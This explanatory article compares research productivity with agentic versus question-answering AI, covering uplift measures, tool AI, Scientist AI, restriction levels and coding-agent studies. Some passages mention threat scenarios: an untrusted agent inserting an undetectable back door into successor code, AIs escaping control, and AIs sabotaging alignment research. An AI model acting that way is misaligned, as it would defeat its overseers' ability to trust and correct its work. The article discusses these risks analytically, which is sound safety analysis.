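# Productivity gap between agentic and question-answering AI in research work

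## Question-answering AI, agents and how research output is measured

Researchers can ask an AI system questions and do the work themselves, or they can hand a piece of work to a system that runs code and experiments on its own. The productivity gap between agentic and question-answering AI is the difference in how much research people get done in these two ways. Finding out why a training run fails, a routine task in machine learning, shows where the difference comes from.

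Suppose a researcher is training a small language model, and after about 2,000 steps the loss (the number that measures the model's error) becomes "NaN", short for "not a number". The researcher pastes the error and the training script into a chat assistant, which suggests a lower learning rate, a common cure for unstable training. The researcher edits the script, restarts the run, waits ten minutes and sees the same failure at the same step. The researcher pastes in the new log, and the assistant suggests printing the loss for each document. The researcher copies the extra lines into the script, reruns it, waits and pastes the output back. This time the log shows which document triggers the failure, and the researcher opens the data file and finds that the document is empty. The assistant explains that the script averages the error over the words in each document, so an empty document makes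 it divide zero by zero, and supplies a line that skips empty documents. The researcher adds the line and restarts the run, and training gets past step 2,000.

With an agent, the researcher types one instruction to find out why the run fails and fix it. The agent opens the script and the log, makes the same wrong guess about the learning rate, reruns the script and reads the same failure. It then adds the extra logging, reruns the script, opens the data file, finds the empty document, adds the filter, checks that training continues and reports what it changed. The two tools may use the same model and make the same series of guesses, but the agent also does the copying, pasting, starting runs and waiting that the person would otherwise do between guesses.

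The size of this difference matters for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems aligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as AI systems using their capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. For safety, some people would use only non-agentic AI in this research, meaning AI that may answer questions but may not act over many steps on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly lists non-agentic systems as safer guardrails for agents. How much this restriction would reduce research output depends on how much more people get done with agents.

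### Who does what

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people apply it to systems that call a tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and systems that adapt over time. OpenAI emphasizes independence in its definition, which they quote, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process. Splitting the work into four steps and asking who does each is more useful for comparing output.

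| | Writes the code | Runs it | Reads the results | Chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering AI | AI, in a chat window; the person copies it | Person | Person, who pastes some of them to the AI | Person, often on the AI's advice |
| Copilot | AI and person, inside the editor | Person | Person, who shows some of them to the AI | Person, often on the AI's advice |
| Agent | AI | AI | AI | AI, within the goal that the person set |

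Question-answering AI, or a chat assistant, replies to a person with text or code, and the person must carry out every action. A copilot offers chat and autocomplete (suggested code that appears as the person types) inside a code editor. The person no longer has to copy code into the editor but still runs and tests it. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) uses "copilot" only for tools that assist a developer without being in charge. An agent is a model with tools and a goal that acts, reads the results and chooses its next step without a person in between.

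A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of tools, and the model returns a request, such as to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

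A scaffold does not always make a model an agent. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance. A script that runs a model's code, returns the error and prompts for a correction exactly three times is a workflow, because the model receives the results but cannot open the data file instead of correcting the code.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank systems by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and place copilots at the operator end. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A laboratory could therefore restrict its strongest model to answering questions, or choose an intermediate arrangement in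 which the model proposes each command and waits for a click. The intermediate arrangement would put a person back between the steps but take much less time than copying and pasting. Whether a non-agentic restriction would permit it depends on how the restriction defines an agent.

Product names are a poor guide to whether a tool is an agent. Chen and colleagues classed the code editor Cursor as a copilot in 2025, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) gave it as its example of a coding agent. A figure for "Cursor users" means little without a date and a description of the features they had switched on.

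### Measuring the same work in different ways

In an example with invented numbers, repairing the failed training run takes 60 minutes with the chat assistant. The researcher is busy throughout, because the waits are too short to start anything else. With the agent, the researcher spends 5 minutes writing the instruction, the agent works for 50 minutes, and the researcher spends 10 minutes checking the fix.

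Hands-on time, the time a person spends on the task, falls from 60 minutes to 15. Wall-clock time, which also counts waiting for the AI, rises from 60 minutes to 65. The agent is therefore four times as fast by hands-on time but slightly slower by wall-clock time. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern, with hands-on time falling by half and total time staying roughly level. Which measure matters more depends on how the researcher uses the 50 minutes of waiting. They gain a great deal if they start two more agents in that time, but nothing if they watch the screen.

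Hands-on time is also hard to record. For the agent, Chen and colleagues added up the gaps between the agent's last action before each user message and its first action after it. This total includes reading and typing, but it would also include breaks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, used a different rule to analyse its own staff's agent transcripts. It counted every ten-minute window that held at least one typed message, and counted each window only once even if the person was steering several agents. This rule counts a ten-second message as ten minutes and may miss a quarter of an hour of silent reading. Recording time by hand can also be difficult. In a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, some developers found it hard to report their time on a task because they did unrelated work while the agent ran.

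Neither time measurement shows whether the answer is right. Correctness is the share of tasks, or of requirements within a task, that the finished work satisfies. Chen and colleagues checked whether the code met all of a task's specifications, while Balepur and colleagues gave partial credit on a list of 15 rules. The two methods can grade the same program very differently. Automatic checks can also pass poor work. For example, a fix that silently skips every document producing an error would get the training run past step 2,000 and hide whatever was wrong with the data.

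Chen and colleagues averaged hands-on time only over correct solutions, which makes sense because a quick wrong answer saves no time. But if people with agents finish hard tasks that people with copilots abandon, the average for agents includes harder tasks, and the comparison may understate the time agents save.

The amount of code is the easiest thing to count but the hardest to interpret. The repair in the example needs one line, but an agent might add 200 lines of logging and tests around it, only some of them useful. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study complained to the agent about ten unexpected files of over a thousand lines each. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cautions that longer or more complex contributions are not necessarily more valuable. Even useful code is only one part of research. According to METR (2026), the value of eight times as much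 code depends on how much code matters relative to thinking, writing and running experiments, and on whether more of one can make up for a lack of another.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

Uplift is output with AI divided by output without it, so 2x means twice as much output. Speed uplift compares how long the same tasks take with and without AI. Value uplift compares the value of all the work done with and without AI. The two would be equal if people kept doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but people change what they work on once some tasks take less time.

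In this example, a researcher works 40 hours a week and can run experiments or build small tools, such as a dashboard for browsing results. The figures are invented, and the example compares using an agent with using no AI.

| Task | Hours each without AI | Hours each with the agent | Worth of each | Number done without AI | Number done with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 10 | 7.5 | 10 points | 4 | 4 |
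| Small tool | 8 | 1 | 2 points | 0 | 10 |

Without AI, building a tool yields a quarter of a point per hour and running an experiment yields a full point, so the researcher builds no tools. With the agent, a tool yields two points per hour and an experiment about 1.3, so the researcher builds the ten tools worth having and spends the other 30 hours on the four experiments.

Without AI, all of this work would have taken 120 hours, 40 for the experiments and 80 for the tools. The researcher did it in 40, so speed tripled. The worth of the week's work rose from 40 points to 60, a value uplift of 1.5x. Both numbers are correct, and the researcher can truthfully claim to work three times as fast.

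The speed figure would have been lower for a different list of tasks. The original four experiments now take 30 hours instead of 40, an uplift of only 1.33x. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give both versions a formula. Let task *j* take $t^0_j$ hours without AI and $t^1_j$ hours with it, and let $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ be the number of times a person does the task before and after AI arrives. Then

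$$\text{uplift on old tasks}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

When the value of the work can be measured in a natural unit, value uplift is the value of the new mix of tasks divided by the value of the old mix. Under certain conditions, it lies between the speedup on old tasks and the speedup on new tasks. The speedup on old tasks underestimates it by leaving out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The speedup on new tasks is too high because it counts the time that work would have taken before AI, when nobody was choosing to do it.

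The range between the bounds can be wide. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and code changes. With AI, a code change takes one hour instead of five, while a document still takes one hour. On METR's assumptions about how the two combine, uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks. The bounds also depend on fairly strict conditions: people must divide their time to get the most value, they must know how much AI speeds up each task, and doubling every task must double the total value. If people misjudge the speedup, the order of the bounds can reverse.

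A "Cadillac task" is METR's name for work that someone takes on only because AI has made it so much easier. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps with a coding agent once it could produce a working app in one go. The agent cut months of effort to minutes, but the author judged the gain in value modest, because having built almost no apps before was evidence that they were not worth much. A few such tasks can dominate an average. METR calculates that if a tenth of the working week goes on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and nothing else changes, speed uplift for the week is 3.9x.

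Speed measures may also understate the benefit of AI when it makes a more valuable task possible, such as an experiment that a researcher lacks the engineering skill to build. Value uplift is the better target for alignment research because the aim is to solve problems, not to produce more dashboards. It is also much harder to observe, which is why most published figures measure speed, correctness or code.

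### The comparison that would measure the gap

An ideal study would keep the people, the model and the tasks the same and change only whether the AI can act. Each researcher would do some tasks with a chat assistant and others with an agent, assigned at random. The assistant would give the best answers it could, and participants would have equal practice with both tools. Graders would judge the work without knowing which tool produced it, and the study would record both the researchers' working time and the total elapsed time. To measure value as well as speed, the study would also need a longer stage in which researchers chose their own tasks from the same set of problems and could run several agents at once, because a fixed list of tasks removes the choices that make value differ from speed.

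Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned students to build the same website with either an agent or a chatbot, both running on the same model. But they limited the chatbot to help with syntax and generic snippets of at most five lines, so the study compares an agent with something weaker than an ordinary chat assistant. Chen and colleagues had each participant use both a copilot and a coding agent, but participants could choose the model only in the copilot. The participants also already used the copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent.

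Most other figures measure different things. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that comparisons of agents' records on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, mix the effects of the model, the tool and the people. The randomized field experiments it reviews compare having AI with not having it. Such experiments are getting harder to run, since many developers in METR's study held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

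Without a direct comparison, the gap between agents and chat assistants can be estimated by dividing their uplifts over no AI. If agents gave an uplift of 3x and chat assistants gave 2x, researchers limited to chat would produce two thirds of what they could with agents. This estimate is valid only if both figures come from similar people and tasks, use the same measure and rest on equally good models. Dividing an agent figure from 2026 by a chat figure from 2023 would wrongly attribute three years of model improvement to the ability to act.

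## Arguments over whether alignment research needs agents

The debate about the difference between AI that answers questions and AI that acts began years before either could do research. It was first about safety, but each side also made claims about usefulness that imply different sizes for the productivity gap.

### Tool AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made an early case for AI that only answers questions. The essay explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky helped run at the time, did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making superhuman AI safe. Its example of a "tool" is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. Both a tool and an agent calculate from their data which action would do best on some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person,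 while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating from acting, so even a superhuman AI could run as a tool. Such a tool might help solve the safety problem, because researchers could inspect its reasoning and test a goal in experiments before giving that goal to an agent.

If this is right, the gap is only the time a person takes to carry out the recommended action. That time hardly matters to someone who was going to drive anyway, but it matters more in research, where each recommendation depends on the result of the previous one, as in the repair of the failed training run.

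Some of Karnofsky's critics objected that an AI may need new data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend what a person should collect next. It might also have a short list of safe actions, such as querying a search engine, and people could drop some review steps once the process had proved reliable. These changes would make the tool more productive only by letting it act, and once enough review steps are gone, a tool that collects its own data is an agent.

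Other critics expected developers to build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that developers so careless about safety would not use safety theory either, and that the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. His reply does not settle whether agents would put those developers ahead, which is the question relevant to productivity.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much more detailed design for non-agentic research, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build Scientist AI.

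The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The world model favours theories that are short and that predict the data well. If $\ell(T)$ is the length of theory $T$ in bits and $D$ is the data, then

$$P(T\mid D)\ \propto\ 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D\mid T)$$

so ten extra bits make a theory about a thousand times less probable unless it predicts the data better. The inference machine averages over all the plausible theories instead of picking one, which should keep it from sounding surer than the data allow.

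In the earlier example of the failed training run, one theory is that the learning rate is too high, and another is that the training data contain a faulty document. Suppose the two theories are equally long, so each starts at 50%. The researcher lowers the learning rate, and the run fails at the same step. If that result had, to use invented numbers, a 10% chance under the learning-rate theory and a 90% chance under the faulty-document theory, their probabilities are now 10% and 90%. The system then looks for the experiment with the highest information gain, meaning the one expected to most reduce the uncertainty between the theories, and recommends printing the loss for each document. The researcher does so and adds the result to the system's data, and the cycle repeats.

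Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three "pillars", each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and reasoning). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. For extra safety, Scientist AI restricts both affordances and goal-directedness. Its training gives it no outcome to prefer, its only action is to output probabilities, and it keeps no memory from one query to the next. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* sets out to pursue the remaining pillar, intelligence.

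Bengio and colleagues expect this system to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", including progress in AI safety, without agents. Their best-known example of non-agentic AI in science is protein structure prediction, which shows how valuable an answer can be when the answer itself is what a field lacks. But biologists have to do their laboratory work whether or not the AI that suggested it is an agent. Many alignment experiments consist of running code, which an agent can do by itself, so leaving the experiments to people probably loses more productivity in alignment research than in biology. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the difference.

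One argument for accepting that loss of productivity is that researchers may not be able to trust an agent's work. Bengio and colleagues warn that an untrusted agent helping to design a supposedly safe successor might propose code with a back door that nobody can find. Because of that risk, researchers would have to check the agent's work very closely or throw it away, so the amount it produced would overstate what they had gained.

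LawZero has since made stronger claims about capability. Its announcement of a mathematical safety argument, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Accuracy here means assigning the right probabilities, and a system could do that very well while researchers still spent their days running its experiments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which contains the argument itself, is more guarded. Its proof concerns how rarely training would produce a dangerous predictor, and it says that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions. The method also needs a way to sort training data into established facts and records of what somebody said. The paper gives requirements for this sorting but no finished algorithm.

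In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that the aim was to show honesty "without losing capability". He thought Scientist AI might even be more capable than current models because its training concentrates on what is true. Wiblin doubted this because, if Bengio were right, companies would be investing more in the approach. Bengio replied that the mathematics was not yet public and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. He said that only the training objective and data processing have to change. But a frontier-scale version would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million. Without a large trained system, nobody can compare Scientist AI with an agent, or even with an ordinary chat assistant.

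### Putting a loop around the answers

A question-answering system becomes an agent when someone puts it in a loop with a scaffold that carries out its replies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that Scientist AI could be made into an agent this way. They proposed security measures and regulation to prevent this, as well as a guardrail in which another copy of the system estimates the risk that an answer would cause harm and blocks the answer if that risk is too high. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that revealing this number would lead to harm, so the surrounding software returns no prediction.

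By 2026 LawZero was planning to build such a loop itself. The newer design by Bengio and colleagues puts any agency in separate code that people can audit, and the predictor screens what that code does. Bengio told Wiblin that an agent could be built this way by having the predictor estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choosing actions based on those estimates. Because software does the screening, the agent would not have to wait for a person at every step. If it worked, researchers might lose little by using it in place of today's agents. They could still lose a great deal under a rule that allowed no agents at all, a case LawZero's newer claims do not cover.

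Critics doubt that the design avoids the dangers of agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that it would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents and would fall short in practice. The short post *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to use the tool as an agent, since it is probably the most effective resource its owner has. The owner could refuse, but would then have to settle for a worse plan.

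### Why tools might fall behind

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents both in getting things done and in intelligence. The argument about getting things done uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how far one can speed up a process by improving only part of it. If a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time and everything else becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

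$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. Branwen's example is a trading system in which a human overseer causes half the delay. However good the software gets, the system can never run more than twice as fast. In the same way, if a researcher spends 20 minutes of every hour copying code, starting runs and reading output, even an instant AI on an instant computer could only triple the researcher's speed.

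On this argument, the gap grows as models improve because the person accounts for a growing share of the time. But a better model may also need fewer rounds. If the chat assistant had suspected an empty document from the start, the researcher in the training example could have finished in one round instead of three, and an agent would have saved less time. Whether the gap grows therefore depends on whether better models mostly speed up each round or mostly reduce the number of rounds. People also give better models harder problems, which increases the number of rounds again.

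Branwen's argument about intelligence is that agents learn more from the same effort because they can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiments to run. For example, suppose a training run saved 1,000 copies of the model along the way, and a researcher wants to find the first copy that shows some fault. Testing copies at random would probably take hundreds of tests, while starting with the middle copy and halving the range each time takes about ten.

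The AI does not have to act to get this saving, though. A chat assistant can name the next copy to test, a person can test it, and the two can repeat this ten times. Scientist AI would also choose each experiment based on earlier results. Involving a person mainly adds delay, which brings the argument back to Amdahl's law. The exception is work where an agent would run thousands of small tests that no person would have the patience for.

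Some of Branwen's evidence concerns how models are trained rather than how they are used. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself. A laboratory can likewise train a model by having it act, then let researchers use it only to answer questions, which would keep much of the benefit. Scientist AI would lose more of the benefit because its training excludes rewards for outcomes.

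Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help. Real agents may not meet this condition, but experiments can test whether they do.

### Assisting with research and doing it

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that alignment researchers should aim for a "minimum viable product", an AI good enough to speed up their work but possibly much weaker than the systems they would eventually need to align. Some alignment researchers objected that good alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing each step by how well it serves a distant goal, and that an AI capable of such reasoning is already dangerous.

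Those who make this objection accept that assisting with research does not require such reasoning. A word processor, for example, helps researchers without having any goals. But an assistant that raised everyone's output by a fifth would leave progress dependent on the number of skilled people, while an AI that did the research itself would let a laboratory get nearly twice as much done by doubling its computers. This implies that question-answering AI would increase productivity modestly, and that the gap between it and agents would be very large once agents are good enough.

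Defenders of Leike's view can answer that consequentialist reasoning comes in degrees. A program trained to prove theorems searches for steps that lead to a proof, but nothing in its training depends on what happens once the proof is finished. If most of alignment research divides into tasks like this, an AI could do most of it without long-term goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes that developers can keep AI within such bounds, arguing that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. If so, a rule that only stops models from acting would slow research and still leave researchers relying on goal-directed models. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, it would restrict affordances but not goal-directedness.

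Other researchers would have people supply the goals. They generate many continuations from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, then keep the promising ones and steer from there. The person is busy the whole time, so this method cannot cut hands-on time as an agent can. Any gain has to come from better ideas, which measures of speed would not capture.

Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). Carlsmith applies Leike's phrase to AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Without such AI, Carlsmith fears, AI could greatly speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work was still limited by how fast people could work. But automating the research need not mean a "hand-off", Carlsmith's term for the point at which people no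 longer play a meaningful part in keeping the work safe and sound. Agents could do the research while people evaluated the results and stepped in only when they found a problem.

How much agents would add to alignment research depends on how easily people can judge the work. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical research, such as testing whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, because experiments provide feedback. Conceptual research, such as working out how a far more capable system might behave, offers much less to test, so people have to judge it mostly by reasoning. An agent that wrote fifty conceptual arguments a day might help researchers no more than a chat assistant that helped them with one. The productivity gap between agents and chat assistants should be wider in empirical work than in conceptual work. Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to narrow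 this difference between the two kinds of work over time, by testing methods for evaluating AI research and for catching AIs that sabotage it.

### Four levels of restriction

The productivity lost to a non-agentic restriction would depend on how strict it is. The table lists four levels, from the strictest rule to no restriction.

| Level | What the AI may do | How the failed training run gets repaired |
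|---|---|---|
| 1. Text answers only | Reply with text or code | The researcher copies and runs everything and reports the results |
| 2. Code execution within a single answer | Run code in an isolated workspace while preparing a reply, then stop | The AI tests a fix on the script and a sample of the data; the researcher applies it to the real run |
| 3. Short runs with a person approving each step | Propose an action, wait for approval, carry it out and read the result | The AI does the work, and the researcher approves each command |
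| 4. Full delegation | Act over many steps until it reaches the goal or a limit | The researcher writes one instruction and checks the fix |

Level 2 is the hardest to define. A model that may run code for hours before it replies is effectively an agent, so a rule at this level would need to cap the time or the number of runs. It would also need to specify what the model can access from its workspace, because a model that can see only a sample of the data may never come across the empty document.

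Karnofsky's tool starts at Level 1, and its short list of safe actions would fit within Level 2. Karnofsky is willing to drop review steps as experience grows, which leads towards Level 3 and, for data collection, perhaps to Level 4. The Scientist AI of 2025 stays at Level 1, with people running the experiments. Bengio and colleagues accept narrow agents, such as one that operates drug-discovery equipment, if limits on what they can do make the risk small enough.

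LawZero's newer plans would allow Level 4 for an agent with the same safety guarantees as its predictor. Bengio does not extend this to companies' current agents, and told Wiblin that using untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI was a "crazy, dangerous bet". Carlsmith would accept Level 4 while people keep evaluating the work, but does not specify how often they should intervene. Branwen recommends no level but expects competition to push users towards Level 4.

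These arguments are mostly about Levels 1 and 4, but the levels in between may matter more to how much productivity a restriction would lose. If Amdahl's law explains most of the gap, Level 3 would still lose much of the agents' advantage, because a person has to be there for every step. If agents do better mainly because they can test their code before handing it over, Level 2 would already recover much of the loss.

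## Experiments that give people a copilot or an agent

Few experiments have compared what people get done with an AI tool that acts for them and with one that leaves the acting to them. Chen and colleagues came closest to the ideal comparison in April and May 2025, when they tested an agent against a copilot. A copilot spares people some of the copying that a chat window requires, so their result may understate the gap between an agent and a chat assistant.

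### Twenty students with Copilot and OpenHands

The participants were 20 students who used GitHub Copilot, one of the most popular copilots, at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Three quarters of them had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each student had 40 minutes for a task with Copilot and 40 minutes for a task of the same type with OpenHands, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and browse the web. The order was random.

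There were six tasks, two each of data analysis, feature development and bug fixing. In one data-analysis task, students had to collect at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, from the web, find out which of two named houses sold for more in 2022, and work out the best time of year to sell. One feature task was to write a function that switches any chart made with Matplotlib, a plotting library, to dark mode and back. One bug-fixing task was to fix a file reader that crashed if the commands in a file were in lower case.

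| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% (5 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Average hands-on time, correct solutions only | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Average total time, correct solutions only | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

A difference in correctness this large would be unlikely if the two tools were equally good (p = 0.02). The agent took slightly longer in total, but students were free to do something else for about 15 of its 28 minutes. Few seem to have used this time, since the study gave them only one task at a time, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there".

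The average total times leave out failures, which makes the two tools look equally fast. If everyone who failed worked for the full 40 minutes, the students spent about 725 minutes with Copilot to get 5 correct solutions (145 minutes each) and about 655 minutes with the agent to get 12 (55 minutes each). An hour with the agent would then have yielded 2.7 times as many correct solutions as an hour with Copilot, even if the student did nothing useful while waiting.

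### Where the saving arose

Writing the first version of the code accounts for little of the difference. With both tools, students typically pasted the task description into the chat and let the AI write the program. But some found that Copilot needed more detailed instructions, because it could not look through the project's files as the agent did.

The agent saved more time before and after that step. To run anything with Copilot, students first had to install the right version of Python and the packages that the project needed. One student estimated that this took about eight minutes, which is most of the 12.6 minutes that the agent saved on average. Students using the agent hardly ever mentioned installation in their messages, because the agent handled it. When debugging, Copilot users always ran the code themselves, while agent users mostly told the agent to run it and then commented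 on what it had done.

These two savings would not carry over equally to research. Researchers who have worked on the same project for months seldom have to set it up again, though reproducing another group's experiment can mean doing the setup from scratch. They have to debug every new experiment. Neither saving requires an agent that works unattended for hours. An AI at Level 2 could install the packages in its own workspace and test its program before handing it over, but the person would still have to set up their own machine.

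The saving seemed to come with a weaker grasp of the code. 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although with so few people this result could be chance (p = 0.07). One said that what the agent generated "seemed kind of hidden". The students reported less mental effort with the agent and felt able to do things they could not have done before, but on balance they preferred to keep using Copilot.

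### How much weight the result can bear

The time figures are the weakest part of the study. Nobody using Copilot solved either of the data-analysis tasks, so the Copilot average covers only features and bugs, while the agent average includes data analysis too. The Copilot average also includes time spent waiting for a reply, which the agent average leaves out. Chen and colleagues report the difference in hands-on time as significant (p = 0.01). But treating the 5 successes with Copilot and the 12 with the agent as separate groups gives the 12.6-minute saving a standard error of nearly 7 minutes, so the true saving could be well above or below half.

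The correctness result is firmer because it includes all 20 students with each tool, and the agent's advantage was similar whichever tool they used first. Still, the difference was only seven solutions. If two more students had succeeded with Copilot and two fewer with the agent, the gap would have been 15 percentage points instead of 35.

Parts of the study's design probably held the agent back. The students lacked practice with it, and for data analysis and bug fixing, the researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and kept only ones that OpenHands had failed to solve by itself. That makes sense for a study of people working with AI, but it leaves out the tasks that a student could have handed over completely, where an agent saves the most hands-on time.

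Other choices in the study may have favored OpenHands. It always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a strong model at the time, while some students may have chosen a weaker one in Copilot. The tasks came with written specifications and involved popular software, so the students had little to work out before they could delegate. Three of the four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The result may still be right, but these are reasons to want an independent replication.

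### One product with and without the ability to act

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of the same product, Copilot Ask and Copilot Agent. This avoids one of the main problems with comparing Copilot and OpenHands, which differ in interface and maker as well as in whether they can act. According to Chen and colleagues (2025), Copilot answers questions and supplies code in ask mode, while in agent mode it decides which files to change and proposes edits and commands.

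In the experiment, 24 developers did the kind of work a new team member does on an existing program. With the agent, their mean completion time was 61.7% lower, making them about 2.6 times as fast. They also rated their workload 57.4% lower on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Their code was not significantly more correct.

A time limit could explain why this result looks like the reverse of the earlier one, in which the agent improved correctness and left total time about the same. If a task takes an hour with a copilot and 23 minutes with an agent, and everyone must stop after 40 minutes, only the agent users hand in a working program, so the researchers record a gain in correctness. Without a time limit, both groups hand in working programs, and the researchers record a gain in time.

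The students' results fit the first case. Three quarters of the attempts with Copilot failed within the 40 minutes, and the ones that succeeded must have been among the quickest, which kept the average time for Copilot low. Appelt and Glauben's results fit the second case if most of their developers could finish the tasks in either mode. The total times may also differ because agents became quicker over the year between the studies, or because tasks that OpenHands could not solve alone were likely to need several rounds of correction. A comparison of 24 developers can easily miss a real improvement in correctness, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that correctness did not improve.

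The 2.6-times figure probably does not apply to researchers working on code they wrote themselves. A newcomer has to find the right file and understand it before changing anything, and an agent can do much of that reading. Newcomers also do such work partly to learn the program. Appelt and Glauben saw developers move from actively collaborating with the AI to passively supervising it, and they worry about over-reliance and the loss of skills. Some of the time saved may have been time the developers would otherwise have spent learning.

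The experiment may also be relevant to intermediate restrictions. In the 2025 version of agent mode, the user still had to accept the proposed edits. If the developers in this experiment worked that way, their saving came under something like Level 3, where a person approves each step. That would be evidence against the argument that keeping a person in the loop loses most of an agent's advantage, at least for tasks short enough that the person is at the screen anyway.

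### Working with the code afterwards

Both experiments ended when the task was done. In research, the code for one experiment is usually reused in the next, so a tool that leaves people with code they do not understand could slow them down later. Balepur and colleagues tested this by giving their 54 students a second task.

In the first task, students had 50 minutes to build a five-by-five version of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than students with the chatbot. The size of that advantage is of limited use because neither tool was typical. The chatbot was limited to short snippets and had no access to the students' code. The agent edited the files directly, but it did less by itself than OpenHands because the students accepted or rejected its edits, looked at the page and reported faults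 back to it.

Afterwards the students answered questions about their own programs without looking at them. In one kind of question they saw two snippets that did the same thing and had to pick the one from their program. Chatbot users were right 96% of the time and agent users 59%, where guessing would average 50%. Agent users were also worse at explaining what a piece of their code was for, scoring 63% to the chatbot users' 86%. The two groups did equally well at predicting what would happen if a given line changed.

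In the second task, everyone used the limited chatbot and had 20 minutes to extend their game with another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. The former agent users did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from a better program raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while understanding it less lowered them by about 20. These estimates are rough because the overall difference could plausibly have been anything from 16 points worse to 24 points better, and the split between the two effects relies on correlations between the students' scores.

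A researcher who still has the agent for the second task can ask it to make the extension, so the loss would matter less than it did for these students. It matters more when the researcher has to decide whether an experiment tested what it was supposed to test. Reviewing the agent's work more carefully may help. The seven students who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, and the six who accepted changes without review scored 62%, though the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. Careful review takes hands-on time, so understanding everything the agent wrote would use up some of the measured time saving.

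The students' instructions are another reason for caution in applying these results to research. Nearly four in five of their messages to the agent just copied requirements from the task sheet. A researcher with an open question has no such sheet and must first work out what to ask for, whichever tool they use.

### Scientific and machine-learning work

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned researchers to an agent or a chat assistant for machine-learning work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews economic studies of AI at work and describes them all as studies of autocomplete or conversational tools rather than agents.

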